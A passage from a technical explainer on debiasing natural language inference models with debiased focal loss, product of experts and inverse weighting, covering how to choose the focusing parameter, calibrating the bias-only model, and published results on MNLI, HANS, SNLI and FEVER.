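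P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_b) P(y | x_s) / P(y)

When the labels are equally common, P(y) makes no difference. If the bias-only model has learned P(y | x_b) and training makes the product match P(y | x), the main model must output P(y | x_s), a prediction that doesn't use the artifact.

Xiong and colleagues point out that inverse weighting, which multiplies each example's cross-entropy by 1/p_b, has the same ideal solution. Weighted cross-entropy is lowest when the main model's probability for each label is proportional to P(y | x) times the weight the example would get if that label were correct. With inverse weighting, that product is P(y | x) divided by the bias-only model's probability for that label, so the artifact cancels out.

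The same reasoning applies to debiased focal loss, whose ideal main model gives each label k a probability proportional to P(k | x) (1 − b_k)^γ. With two labels and γ = 1, this is identical to the solution for inverse weighting, because 1 − b_k is the probability of the other label, and multiplying by one of the two probabilities has the same effect as dividing by the other. With three labels, the two solutions differ. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions. If the other 20 are split evenly between neutral and entailment, and the bias-only model has learned these proportions, inverse weighting brings the total weight of each label to 100. Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 gives contradiction a total of 3.2 and each other label 8.1, so "not" becomes evidence against contradiction in the reweighted data. How far the correction overshoots or falls short depends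 on γ.

The independence assumption can also fail, as Clark and colleagues showed with a second synthetic dataset. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis, which usually matched the label, and another to the end, which indicated whether the first was informative or random. The bias-only model received only the first token. When that token was random, an unbiased model would have given the label it suggested a probability of about 33 per cent, but the product of experts gave it 22.5 per cent on average. The main model had learned to use the second token to detect when the bias-only model was unreliable and cancel its contribution. Debiased focal loss could cause a similar error, because examples where a random token happens to match the label would lose most of their weight.

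### Related weights and masks

Clark and colleagues used the weight 1 − p_b as a simple baseline for their methods. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that this weighting is debiased focal loss with γ = 1. The following table compares it with inverse weighting on the same 1,000 examples. The middle columns give each group's share of the total weight.

| Weight | p_b = 0.9 (%) | p_b = 1/3 (%) | p_b = 0.05 (%) | Effective sample size |
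|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 − p_b | 16.9 | 56.3 | 26.8 | 549 |
| (1 − p_b)² | 2.6 | 58.1 | 39.3 | 374 |
| 1/p_b | 18.7 | 25.2 | 56.1 | 293 |

Inverse weighting puts the most weight on examples that contradict the bias but leaves a substantial share on those that fit the artifact. It is also sensitive to errors when p_b is small, whereas debiased focal loss is sensitive to errors when p_b is near 1. If p_b falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the inverse weight rises from 20 to 100, while (1 − p_b)² only rises from 0.90 to 0.98. A single mislabelled example with a tiny p_b can therefore dominate a batch under inverse weighting. If p_b rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the inverse weight barely changes, but (1 − p_b)² falls a hundredfold, so an overconfident bias-only model can almost eliminate the contribution of examples that fit the artifact under debiased focal loss.

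*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses inverse weights to search an ordinary trained network for a smaller network inside it that relies less on a shortcut. It computes the weights from the size of each group, without a bias-only model. With C equally common classes and a share ρ of examples that fit the bias, those examples get a weight of 1/(Cρ) and the others get (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). With three classes and ρ = 0.8, the weights are 0.42 and 3.33. A bias-only model that had learned these proportions exactly would give p_b = ρ for the first group and p_b = (1 − ρ)/(C − 1) for the second, so both weights equal 1/(C p_b).

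*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) changes the main model's scores instead of weighting examples. The task is answering questions about images, where a model can guess that a banana is yellow without using the image. *RUBi* passes the output of a question-only model through a sigmoid to get a mask, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and multiplies the main model's scores by this mask before the softmax. In the paper's example, the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for the other colours. When the banana is yellow, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.80 to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. When the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

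RUBi can therefore raise the loss above ordinary cross-entropy, as a product of experts can. A higher loss doesn't guarantee a larger gradient for the correct answer's score, though, because the mask also multiplies that gradient. A loss of 1.20 corresponds to a probability of 0.30, so if the mask for "green" is 0.3, the gradient for its score has size 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.21, compared with 0.50 without the mask. A small mask value also moves a negative score up towards zero, which can make an unlikely answer more likely. In RUBi, unlike in debiased focal loss, the main loss also updates part of the question-only network.

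### Weights based on confidence alone

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name "product of experts" for a different method from the one above, a weighted cross-entropy on SNLI that never multiplies two predictions. Each example's weight is 1/(c^λ + ε), where c is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, λ is 1.5 and ε is a constant. Mathew then divides each weight by the average.

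This formula resembles inverse weighting, but it uses the bias-only model's confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. An example gets the same weight whether the model puts 0.9 on the correct label or on a wrong one. In the set of 1,000 examples, the bias-contradicting group's share of the weight would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, whereas debiased focal loss raises it to 39 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the weight would go to the examples where the bias-only model is at chance. Favouring these examples can still weaken an artifact, but the method gives less weight to the examples that most directly contradict the shortcut.

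Mathew reports that the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45 per cent, while accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.3 to 89.1. This is weak evidence that the method works. Mathew reports no test on HANS or the hard subset of SNLI, and only summarises the behavioural tests, as gains between 1.6 and 3.3 per cent. According to the abstract, an ablation found the best λ, but that ablation is labelled "simulated" in the caption of the corresponding chart. The printed weights also don't fit the formula, since they differ about tenfold between confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, where the formula gives a ratio of at most 3.7.

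## Choosing the focusing parameter

The focusing parameter γ sets how sharply an example's weight, (1 − p_b)^γ, falls as p_b rises. The main model keeps part of the shortcut if γ is too small and learns to predict against it if γ is too large. Under idealised assumptions, there is often a value in between that removes the shortcut exactly, which depends on the number of labels and the strength of the artifact. Real datasets don't meet these assumptions, so developers have to choose γ by experiment, which is hard without data from outside the training distribution.

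### What the loss aims at

The derivation below is not taken from a published paper. It extends to debiased focal loss the reasoning that Xiong and colleagues apply to inverse weighting. With unlimited training data and a fully flexible main model, the loss is lowest when the main model's probability for each label k is

m_k ∝ P(k | x) (1 − b_k)^γ

where b_k is the bias-only model's probability for that label. If the artifact x_b and the remaining information x_s are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, the decomposition used by Clark and colleagues replaces P(k | x) with P(k | x_s) P(k | x_b). With a bias-only model that has learned P(k | x_b) correctly, this becomes

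m_k ∝ P(k | x_s) × b_k (1 − b_k)^γ

The main model should learn only P(k | x_s). The other factor, b_k (1 − b_k)^γ, is what remains of the shortcut, and it affects the model unless it is the same for every label.

With two labels, the ratio of this factor between them is (b_1/b_2)^(1 − γ). Setting γ to 1 makes the ratio 1, so the shortcut cancels exactly, however strong it is. Setting γ to 2 inverts the ratio, so an artifact that favours a label by four to one in the training data counts four to one against it in the main model.

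With three labels, the exact value depends on the strength of the artifact. Suppose the artifact suggests one label with probability p and leaves the other two equally likely. Setting the factors equal gives

γ = log(2p / (1 − p)) / log((1 + p) / (2(1 − p)))

The exact γ is close to 2 when p is just above one third and falls slowly towards 1 as p approaches 1. The table gives its value for several artifact strengths. The last three columns give the probability that the ideal main model assigns to the label the artifact suggests when the rest of the input contains no evidence. A model that ignored the artifact would assign 33 per cent.

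| p | Exact γ | γ = 1 (%) | γ = 2 (%) | γ = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.87 | 36 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 43 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 47 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 49 | 9 | 1 |

For this kind of artifact, a γ of 1 always corrects too little and a γ of 2 always corrects too much. The overcorrection at 2 is negligible for a faint artifact but large for a strong one. The γ that exactly corrects a faint artifact is one less than the number of labels, so it would be 9 for a task with ten labels.

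A dataset contains artifacts of many strengths, and no single γ can cancel all of them exactly. Sometimes no value can do so even for one input. If the bias-only model gives the three labels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, cancelling its preference for the first label over the second requires a γ of 1.24, but cancelling its preference for the first over the third requires 2.21. Inverse weighting and the product of experts don't have this problem.

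Unequal label frequencies cause a separate problem. Suppose one label makes up 60 per cent of the data, two others make up 20 per cent each, and there is no artifact. The bias-only model can then learn only these frequencies. With γ at 2, the common label gets a weight of 0.16 and the others 0.64, so the main model underestimates the common label's probability by a factor of four relative to the others. Clark and colleagues leave label frequencies out of their product of experts, partly because MNLI's labels are balanced and partly because they wanted to remove such preferences in visual question answering.

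The same formula helps explain why in-distribution accuracy falls as γ rises. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two labels, exact debiasing changes the best in-distribution prediction whenever the bias-only model gives the predicted label a higher probability than it has given the whole input. Suppose the bias-only model gives a label a probability of 0.8. With γ at 1, the main model drops that label if its probability given the whole input is below 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.94 with γ at 2 and 0.985 with γ at 3. If the label's probability given the whole input is 0.9, the main model therefore chooses the other label with γ at 2, even though the evidence apart from the artifact favours the first label by more than two to one.

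### The independence assumption

Independence given the label is doubtful in NLI. It would mean, for example, that among contradictions, the word "sleeping" is equally common in hypotheses whatever the premise. But the word should be more common when the premise is a caption that describes an activity.

Word overlap violates the assumption more clearly. In about half of the MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to break the overlap rule, only the premise contains a negation. A main model can use the negation to recognise that overlap is misleading in those pairs, but the overlap-based bias-only model gives the same probabilities with or without the negation.

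Xiong and colleagues also prove that the decomposition follows from an account of how the data were selected. They start from a hypothetical neutral dataset in which the artifact is unrelated to the label. Each example has an intended label that depends only on the artifact, and the real dataset keeps the examples whose true label matches the intended one. This may be a reasonable description of workers who use "not" whenever they need a contradiction. It excludes workers who choose their wording to suit the premise, because the intended label can depend only on the artifact.

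### A test on synthetic artifacts

Clark and colleagues added tokens to MNLI hypotheses in experiments that come close to testing the derivation, because the exact strength of each artifact is known. They trained a recurrent network with several methods, including reweighting with γ = 1, and chose the tokens at random in the out-of-distribution test.

In the Indicator version, a token at the start of the hypothesis matches the correct label 80 per cent of the time. In the Excluder version, the token nearly always rules out a label. In the Dependent version, a final token shows whether the first one is informative.

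| Accuracy with random tokens (%) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Trained on random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The last row is an upper bound, since a model trained on random tokens has no shortcut to learn.

**Indicator.** The bias-only probabilities should be about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for which the exact γ is 1.4. A γ of 1 should therefore weaken the shortcut without removing it, and the results are consistent with this. Reweighting closed 63 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and the upper bound. The reweighted model was still 7 points more accurate when the tokens were informative than when they were random, compared with 17 points after ordinary training. But the product of experts, which should cancel the shortcut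 completely, also left a difference of 5 points, so some of the remaining reliance on the shortcut must come from differences between real training and the ideal case.

For the excluder, the bias-only model gives the token's label a probability of about 0.03 and the other two labels about 0.485 each. With γ at 1, the ideal main model would still give the token's label only 5.5 per cent in the absence of other evidence. Reweighting closed 21 per cent of the gap, while the product of experts closed 85 per cent.

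The exact γ for Excluder would be about 4.4, more than twice the usual default. At that value, the 3 per cent of examples whose token matches the label would carry a third of the total weight. Any exact reweighting must give them this much weight, because they are the only examples in which the token's label is correct. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias. As the share of matching examples approaches zero, the exact γ grows without limit.

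The **dependent** version breaks the independence assumption, and no single γ can correct for the shortcut in every example. When the final token marks the first one as informative, the first token matches the label 90 per cent of the time, but the bias-only model learns only the average rate of about 79 per cent. Cancelling the shortcut in the informative examples would take a γ of about 2, while the random examples need no correction. With γ at 1, the ideal main model would assign the first token's label a probability of 68 per cent in the informative examples and 11 per cent in the random ones, again without other evidence.

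Learned-Mixin, a variant of the product of experts, did better on Dependent. It raises the bias-only probabilities to a power that the main model learns to set for each example. Clark and colleagues found that this power was essentially zero for one value of the final token and averaged 1.91 for the other, and accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent. Debiased focal loss has no equivalent, since γ is the same for every example.

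These results support the derivation's ranking of the three cases, but they don't test its exact values. The derivation predicts that γ = 1.4 would do better on Indicator and γ = 4.4 on Excluder, but Clark and colleagues ran the reweighting only at γ = 1.

### Values used in practice

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 in their main experiments because it "works well in practice". They do not derive an ideal value. The original focal loss paper also used 2, but for a different problem.

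They also tried γ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for BERT trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. A γ of 3 gave the best average HANS accuracy over four runs, 71.95 per cent compared with 69.26 at the default, but accuracy on the MNLI development set fell from 83.95 to 82.76. Part of the HANS gain may be luck. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points at γ = 3, so an average of four has a standard error of about 0.7. If all five values were equally good, and each average were this uncertain, the best of the five would still look about 0.8 points better than it was. The gain was 2.7 points, so a γ of 3 probably did help.

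This doesn't fit the derivation, which gives an exact value below 2 when overlap suggests entailment and the other two labels are equally likely. At the default of 2, the main model should already predict entailment too rarely on HANS. But it was still much more accurate on the entailment examples than on the others, so it was still relying on overlap. The bias-only model's probabilities may have been wrong. Another possible reason is that the whole input nearly determines the label in most MNLI pairs, in which case almost any γ has the same ideal solution and the weights mainly affect what the model learns first. The ideal values are therefore useful for judging how γ should change with the number of labels and the kind of artifact, but they predict the best setting for BERT poorly.

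Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues plotted accuracy on SNLI against γ for InferSent and BERT. As γ increased, InferSent's accuracy fell on the ordinary test set but rose on the hard subset over a wide range of values. They attribute the fall to the loss of artifacts that are useful on in-distribution data. BERT's plot was similar, but the trade-off was worse for InferSent, the weaker model.

Accuracy on the hard subset is a questionable guide to the best γ. The artifact is reversed in that subset, so accuracy can keep rising as γ increases past the value that cancels the shortcut. In the two-label case, a γ of 2 is ideal for test data where the artifact is as strong as in training but points to the wrong label. A developer who picks the γ with the highest accuracy on the hard subset may therefore choose a model that has learned to predict against the artifact.

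The best γ depends on how strong the artifact is in the data the model will be used on. If an artifact favours one of two labels by four to one in training and by three to two in the new data, the ideal γ is about 0.7. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets. They chose γ separately for each dataset because the datasets contain different amounts of the SNLI artifacts. They selected it from seven values between 0.4 and 5, using that dataset's development data where possible.

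### The model-selection problem

Developers normally choose a parameter like γ by comparing accuracy on validation data held out from the training set. Those data contain the same artifact, so a model that uses it scores higher, and the best γ appears to be close to zero. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) describes the same problem on Waterbirds, a set of images where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. When the validation and training data have the same distribution, developers who select by average accuracy tend to choose poor settings for debiasing methods.

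Both of the early papers that tuned a debiasing parameter tuned it on the test set. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of a penalty they had added to Learned-Mixin to stop the main model from ignoring the bias-only predictions. They said they would ideally use a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one, and they called their choice "an important caveat". The penalty strengths they selected ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets, so a value that works on one dataset may be far from the best value for another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also noted that HANS has no development set, then tuned γ on HANS "to provide a fair comparison" with Clark and colleagues. The result at γ = 3 therefore shows what the method can achieve with the right setting, while the result at the default is closer to what a developer could expect without access to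 the test data.

Xiong and colleagues also selected models on the HANS test set in 2021, for the same reason. In *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), Puli, Joshi and colleagues instead used 1,000 examples from the HANS training set. This keeps the test examples out of the selection, but both sets come from the same project and were built to expose the same shortcut, so the approach still assumes that the developer has examples of the shift in advance.

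Puli and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can solve the problem in general from training data alone. In their setting, the relation between the label and the shortcut can change between datasets, while the relation between the label and the real signal stays fixed. They show that for any algorithm there is a family of such datasets where an ideal model is 90 per cent accurate on every dataset, but the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one.

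The proof constructs two families that share a training distribution. Any model that beats chance throughout one family must fall below chance somewhere in the other. Developers therefore cannot tell from the training data alone which feature is the shortcut. They need to know this anyway to build the bias-only model for debiased focal loss, and they can use the same knowledge to choose γ.

### Ways to choose without the test set

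For their version of the loss, Orgad and Belinkov propose using the strongest debiasing that keeps accuracy above 95 per cent of the best accuracy achieved. They tried γ at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, together with four temperatures that soften the auxiliary model's probabilities, and picked the highest γ and lowest temperature that met the threshold. Training collapsed when γ was too high, so accuracy can be used to decide when to stop raising it.

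The rule is meant to work without labels for the groups that the bias affects. However, Orgad and Belinkov needed those labels to balance their validation data so that each class had the same mix of demographic groups. On validation data with the original imbalance, debiasing would probably reduce accuracy more, and the rule would stop earlier.

The threshold is also arbitrary. On Indicator, ordinary training reached 86.5 per cent with informative tokens, so the rule would require at least 82.2. A model that ignored the tokens would score 78.9 and fail, as would the product of experts, at 81.3. The weaker reweighting at γ = 1 would pass, with 82.7. With InferSent on SNLI, a γ of 2 kept only 87 per cent of the original test accuracy and would also fail. The rule limits how much accuracy debiasing can lose, but it can't identify the γ that removes the shortcut.

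A more direct method is to reweight the validation set so that the artifact no longer predicts the label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli et al., 2021) holds out 20% of the training data, reweights it, and uses it to select the final model. Each example's weight is P(y)/P(y | z), where z is the artifact. When labels are balanced, this weight is proportional to 1/p_b, so the bias-only model already provides it.

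Suppose 1,000 validation hypotheses contain "not", of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailed. A model that labels them all contradictions has an ordinary accuracy of 80 per cent. If each example is weighted by 1/p_b, a contradiction counts 1.25 and any other example counts 10, so each label has a total weight of 1,000 and the same model scores 33 per cent. A developer could train with several values of γ and keep the one with the highest weighted accuracy. Weighted accuracy is noisier than ordinary accuracy, about as precise as an estimate from 424 equally weighted examples, and it depends on the bias-only model's probabilities being right.

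Choosing settings on reweighted validation data worked well on images. Puli and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds where 90 per cent of the training and validation birds had the usual background and the test set reversed the pattern. A method that was given the background during training and tuned this way scored 87.2 per cent, compared with 68.0 for ordinary training. However, they tuned debiased focal loss on the HANS examples, so this result is only indirect evidence that the procedure would find a good γ.

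Developers can also divide the validation set into groups and select the γ with the highest accuracy on the worst group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses this criterion for all the methods it compares, including those that don't use group labels in training. Where group labels are unavailable, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) infers groups in which the shortcut relates differently to the label, and reports near-optimal worst-group accuracy. For a known artifact, developers can group examples by whether the bias-only model predicts them correctly. The examples it gets wrong are a hard subset, though, so a γ that does well on them should not greatly lower accuracy on the rest.

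Another option is to measure how much the trained model still relies on the shortcut. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the shortcut in each test example, records the average change in the model's prediction, and uses the result to decide what kind of correction to apply. The same measurement could guide the choice of γ. If adding the artifact still moves predictions towards the label it suggests, γ is too low, and if it moves them away, γ is too high. This would be easy to test with Clark and colleagues' tokens, which carry no meaning, but much harder with "not", because adding it usually changes the correct label as well.

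All these methods depend on having enough validation examples that contradict the artifact. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that model selection was unreliable when there were few such examples. On one medical image dataset with automatically generated group labels, selection was little better than picking a model at random. Methods with few settings to tune were less affected, because each extra configuration is another chance for a model to fit those few examples by luck. Debiased focal loss has this advantage if developers compare only a few values of γ and keep the other settings fixed.

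## Calibrating the bias-only model

Even with a well-chosen γ, the weights will be poor if the bias-only model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives a label a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 examples, that label should be correct on about 80 of them.

Accuracy doesn't reveal calibration errors. In the earlier example of 100 hypotheses with "not", 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailed. Suppose one bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 and the other two labels 0.025 each, while a second gives contradiction 0.80 and the others 0.10 each. Both pick contradiction every time and are right 80 per cent of the time, but only the second is calibrated. With γ at 2, correcting 0.95 to 0.80 raises the weight of each contradiction sixteenfold, from 0.0025 to 0.04. The weight of each of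 the other 20 examples falls only from 0.95 to 0.81, so the contradictions' share of the total weight rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

The next table shows what the ideal main model would learn under the same assumptions as the derivation of the exact γ. The artifact suggests a label that is correct 80 per cent of the time. The last two columns give the main model's probability for that label when the rest of the input contains no evidence. A model that ignored the artifact would give the label a probability of 33 per cent.

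| Bias-only probability | Weight at γ = 2 | Main model, γ = 1 (%) | Main model, γ = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (underconfident) | 0.16 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 0.04 | 47 | 16 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.0025 | 17 | 1 |

An overconfident bias-only model has much the same effect as a higher γ. With γ at 1, a model that gives 0.95 affects the main model almost as much as a calibrated one does with γ at 2. Calibration alone doesn't make debiased focal loss cancel the shortcut exactly, though. With γ at 2, the shortcut would cancel if the bias-only model gave 0.70, which is underconfident. Calibration still helps because the strength of the correction then depends on γ and the artifact, and no longer on the bias-only model's level of confidence.

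### What miscalibration does to the main model

The product of experts and inverse weighting can recover P(y | x_s), the prediction from the true signal, only if the bias-only model has learned the true probabilities. Xiong and colleagues analysed what happens when it has not.

With two labels, take all the examples where the bias-only model gives label 1 the probability l, and let l₀ be the share of them whose correct label is 1. The calibration error is |l − l₀|. Let A be the share on which the debiased model picks the same label as the true signal:

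A = P(argmax_k m_k = argmax_k P(k | x_s))

According to Theorem 1, A falls as |l − l₀| grows beyond a threshold δ. The threshold is lower when the labels are inherently uncertain, meaning that even the true signal leaves substantial doubt about the answer.

A worked case shows why. Miscalibration multiplies the main model's odds for label 1 by

[l₀ / (1 − l₀)] / [l / (1 − l)]

If l₀ is 0.80 and l is 0.95, this divides the odds by 4.75. When an example's true signal gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 1.9, and the main model still picks label 1. When the probability is 0.7, the odds fall from 2.3 to 0.5, and the main model picks the wrong label. For a signal of 0.9, l must pass 0.97 to change the choice, an error of 0.17, while an error of 0.10 is enough for a signal of 0.7.

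By Theorem 2, the earlier result on in-distribution accuracy, debiasing changes the best prediction when the bias-only model assigns that label a higher probability than its probability given the whole input. Overconfidence makes this more common. If the bias-only model assigns 0.95 where 0.80 would be right, the main model also rejects labels whose probability given the whole input is between 0.80 and 0.95. Debiased focal loss with two labels has the same threshold at γ = 1. At γ = 2, the same overconfidence raises the threshold from 0.94 to 0.997, so the main model would reject the artifact's label even where it is almost certainly correct.

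### Measuring calibration

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that most of the networks they tested were miscalibrated, typically by 4 to 10 per cent. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident. A hypothesis-only model could hardly reach that accuracy without memorising examples, so memorisation and overconfidence are likely to occur together.

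The usual check is a reliability diagram. Developers sort held-out predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the label the model picks, so that one bin might hold all predictions between 0.8 and 0.9. They then plot the share of correct predictions in each bin against confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains. Expected calibration error therefore averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_m in each bin m:

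ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

This measure covers only the label the model picks, whereas debiased focal loss needs the probability of the correct label. On bias-contradicting examples, those are usually different labels. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, propose a class-wise version. For each label k, it sorts all examples by the probability the model gives to k, whether or not k is the model's choice, and compares that probability with how often k is correct. The result is an average over the K labels:

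class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_m (n_mk / n) |frequency_mk − probability_mk|

One image classifier passed a statistical test of calibration on the labels it chose, even though its probabilities were too high in every bin for one class and too low in every bin for another.

A bias-only model can have a low calibration error without having learned the bias. As Kull and colleagues point out, a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall label frequencies is almost perfectly calibrated. If the labels are balanced, debiased focal loss would use such a model to weight every example equally, which would not reduce the main model's reliance on the shortcut. Cross-entropy on held-out data is a useful second check because it penalises uninformative probabilities as well as miscalibrated ones.

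### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Developers freeze the trained classifier, divide all its scores by one number T, and apply the softmax as usual:

p_k = exp(u_k / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

T is set to the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. A value above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In the example with "not", a T of 1.75 lowers 0.95 to 0.80. Scaling by T never changes how the labels rank by probability, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that this single parameter often worked as well as or better than much more flexible methods.

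One temperature can't fix errors that differ between labels. An overlap model might give entailment too much probability at every level of confidence, for example, and softening all its predictions would not remove that preference. Dirichlet calibration, the method that Kull and colleagues introduced, can correct this kind of error. It takes the logarithm of each predicted probability, multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix W, adds a vector c, and applies the softmax:

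p′ = softmax(W log p + c)

The diagonal of W adjusts confidence separately for each label. The other entries let the probability of one label affect the correction to another, and c raises or lowers a label's score by the same amount on every example. With three labels there are 12 numbers to fit, again by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data. A penalty on c and the off-diagonal entries limits overfitting. Temperature scaling is the special case where W has 1/T on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c is zero. The name comes from a derivation that assumes the predictions for each class follow a Dirichlet distribution, but the method doesn't depend on that assumption.

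Both methods need predictions on examples that the classifier did not train on, but the debiasing weights apply to the training set itself. If the bias-only model has memorised training examples, a correction fitted to its held-out predictions will be too weak for them. Out-of-fold predictions solve both problems, because developers can fit the correction to the same probabilities that set the weights. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied temperature scaling out of fold to 13 configurations of recent classifiers, and it cut one small model's calibration error on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037.

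### The experiment on BERT

Xiong and colleagues added a calibration step between training the bias-only model and training the main model. Dirichlet calibration cut the bias-only model's calibration error from 7.11 to 1.73 per cent on FEVER, and from 9.83 to 4.47 per cent for the overlap features used with HANS. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Test set | Uncalibrated (%) | Calibrated (%) |
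|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | FEVER-Symmetric | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Inverse weighting | FEVER-Symmetric | 60.8 | 63.8 |
| Product of experts | HANS | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| Inverse weighting | HANS | 68.4 | 69.4 |

All four results improved, and the gains were larger on FEVER-Symmetric, where the calibration error also fell more. FEVER-Symmetric is small, so the exact size of those gains is uncertain.

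Some of the gain on HANS may come from correcting a poor bias-only model, which would not have been necessary with a better-trained one. Dirichlet calibration can change which label a model picks, and it raised the overlap model's own accuracy from 54.8 to 69.9 per cent. These figures presumably treat neutral and contradiction as one label, in which case always answering "non-entailment" would be right about two thirds of the time. The uncalibrated model did worse than that, so it must have predicted entailment far too often.

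Calibration brought only small gains on the hypothesis-only hard subset, probably because the overcorrection that an overconfident bias-only model causes raises accuracy there but not on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric. Calibration lowered Learned-Mixin's accuracy on HANS. Learned-Mixin already rescales the bias-only probabilities, much as a temperature does, so it had less to gain, but that doesn't explain why it got worse. Results on images were inconsistent.

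### Does the result carry over to debiased focal loss?

Xiong and colleagues did not test debiased focal loss, or any bias-only model trained jointly with the main model. No one seems to have published a test of calibration with focal-type weights since, so any conclusion about these weights has to rest on the mathematics.

With two labels and γ at 1, debiased focal loss has the same ideal solution as inverse weighting, so Theorem 1 applies directly. Calibration should matter more with three labels and a higher γ. In the example with "not", correcting 0.95 to 0.80 shrinks the ratio of the weight of a training example that contradicts the artifact to the weight of one that fits it. The ratio shrinks by a factor of 4.8 under inverse weighting. Under debiased focal loss, it shrinks by a factor of 4.3 with γ at 1 and 19 with γ at 2, the default of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

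The benefit of calibration depends on whether the bias-only model is overconfident or underconfident. With three labels, a γ of 2 already overcorrects for a strong artifact. Calibrating an overconfident model would reduce the overcorrection, while calibrating an underconfident one could make it worse. Developers should therefore calibrate the model before choosing γ.

Tuning γ well can also replace part of the calibration. With two labels, the ideal main model depends on γ and the temperature T only through the ratio γ/T, so doubling T has the same effect as halving γ. A developer with good validation data for tuning γ would therefore gain little from temperature scaling. Dirichlet calibration could still help, because no value of γ corrects a bias-only model that favours one label too much.

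In joint training, the bias-only model changes with every batch, so a correction fitted once soon becomes outdated. Developers could refit the temperature at intervals on held-out examples, which takes little compute. Guo and colleagues fitted theirs in about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. Freezing the bias-only model beforehand is simpler, and Xiong and colleagues found their gains in that setting.

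Later papers mostly use the bias-only probabilities without calibrating them. *DBR* (2025) includes the weight 1 − p_b as a baseline and takes p_b directly from the first model's softmax. Mathew recommends a well-calibrated bias-only model but reports no experiment comparing calibrated and uncalibrated ones.

Some work on images deliberately makes the biased model's predictions more extreme. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) weights examples by (1 − p_b)^q, with q between 0 and 1, and trains both models together. Its biased model uses a loss that emphasises examples the model already predicts well. With three labels and that loss's strength set to 0.5, an ideal model would give a probability of 0.97 to a label that is correct 80 per cent of the time, if the other two labels were equally likely.

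Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the method on images of digits whose colour usually matches the digit. When only 0.5 per cent of the training images broke the pattern, accuracy on unbiased test data was 71.6 per cent with the method and 43.7 per cent with ordinary training. When 20 per cent broke it, accuracy was 85.2 per cent with the method and 94.9 per cent with ordinary training. They suggest that colour was probably no longer easier to learn than the digit. Overcorrection by an overconfident biased model would also produce these results, but they did not test a calibrated biased model.

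*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) argues that reweighting works better when the biased model overfits to the bias. This conflicts with the case for calibration less than it seems to, because only 1 per cent of the training images in its analysis contradict the bias, so even a calibrated model would give the biased label a probability of about 0.99. The main danger there is that the biased model also learns the few contradicting images, which would then receive less weight. Artifacts in NLI are much weaker, so a bias-only model that gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.99 for every hypothesis containing "not" would greatly overestimate how often the word indicates a contradiction.

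## Results on language inference and fact verification

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested debiased focal loss on FEVER, SNLI and MNLI, with γ fixed at 2 in the main experiments. They used BERT as the main model on all three datasets. On SNLI and MNLI they also trained InferSent, which lacks BERT's pretraining on large amounts of text. The bias-only model received only the claim or the hypothesis, except in the HANS experiment, where it received the overlap features.

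Each table cell shows accuracy on the out-of-distribution test, followed in brackets by accuracy on ordinary development or test data.

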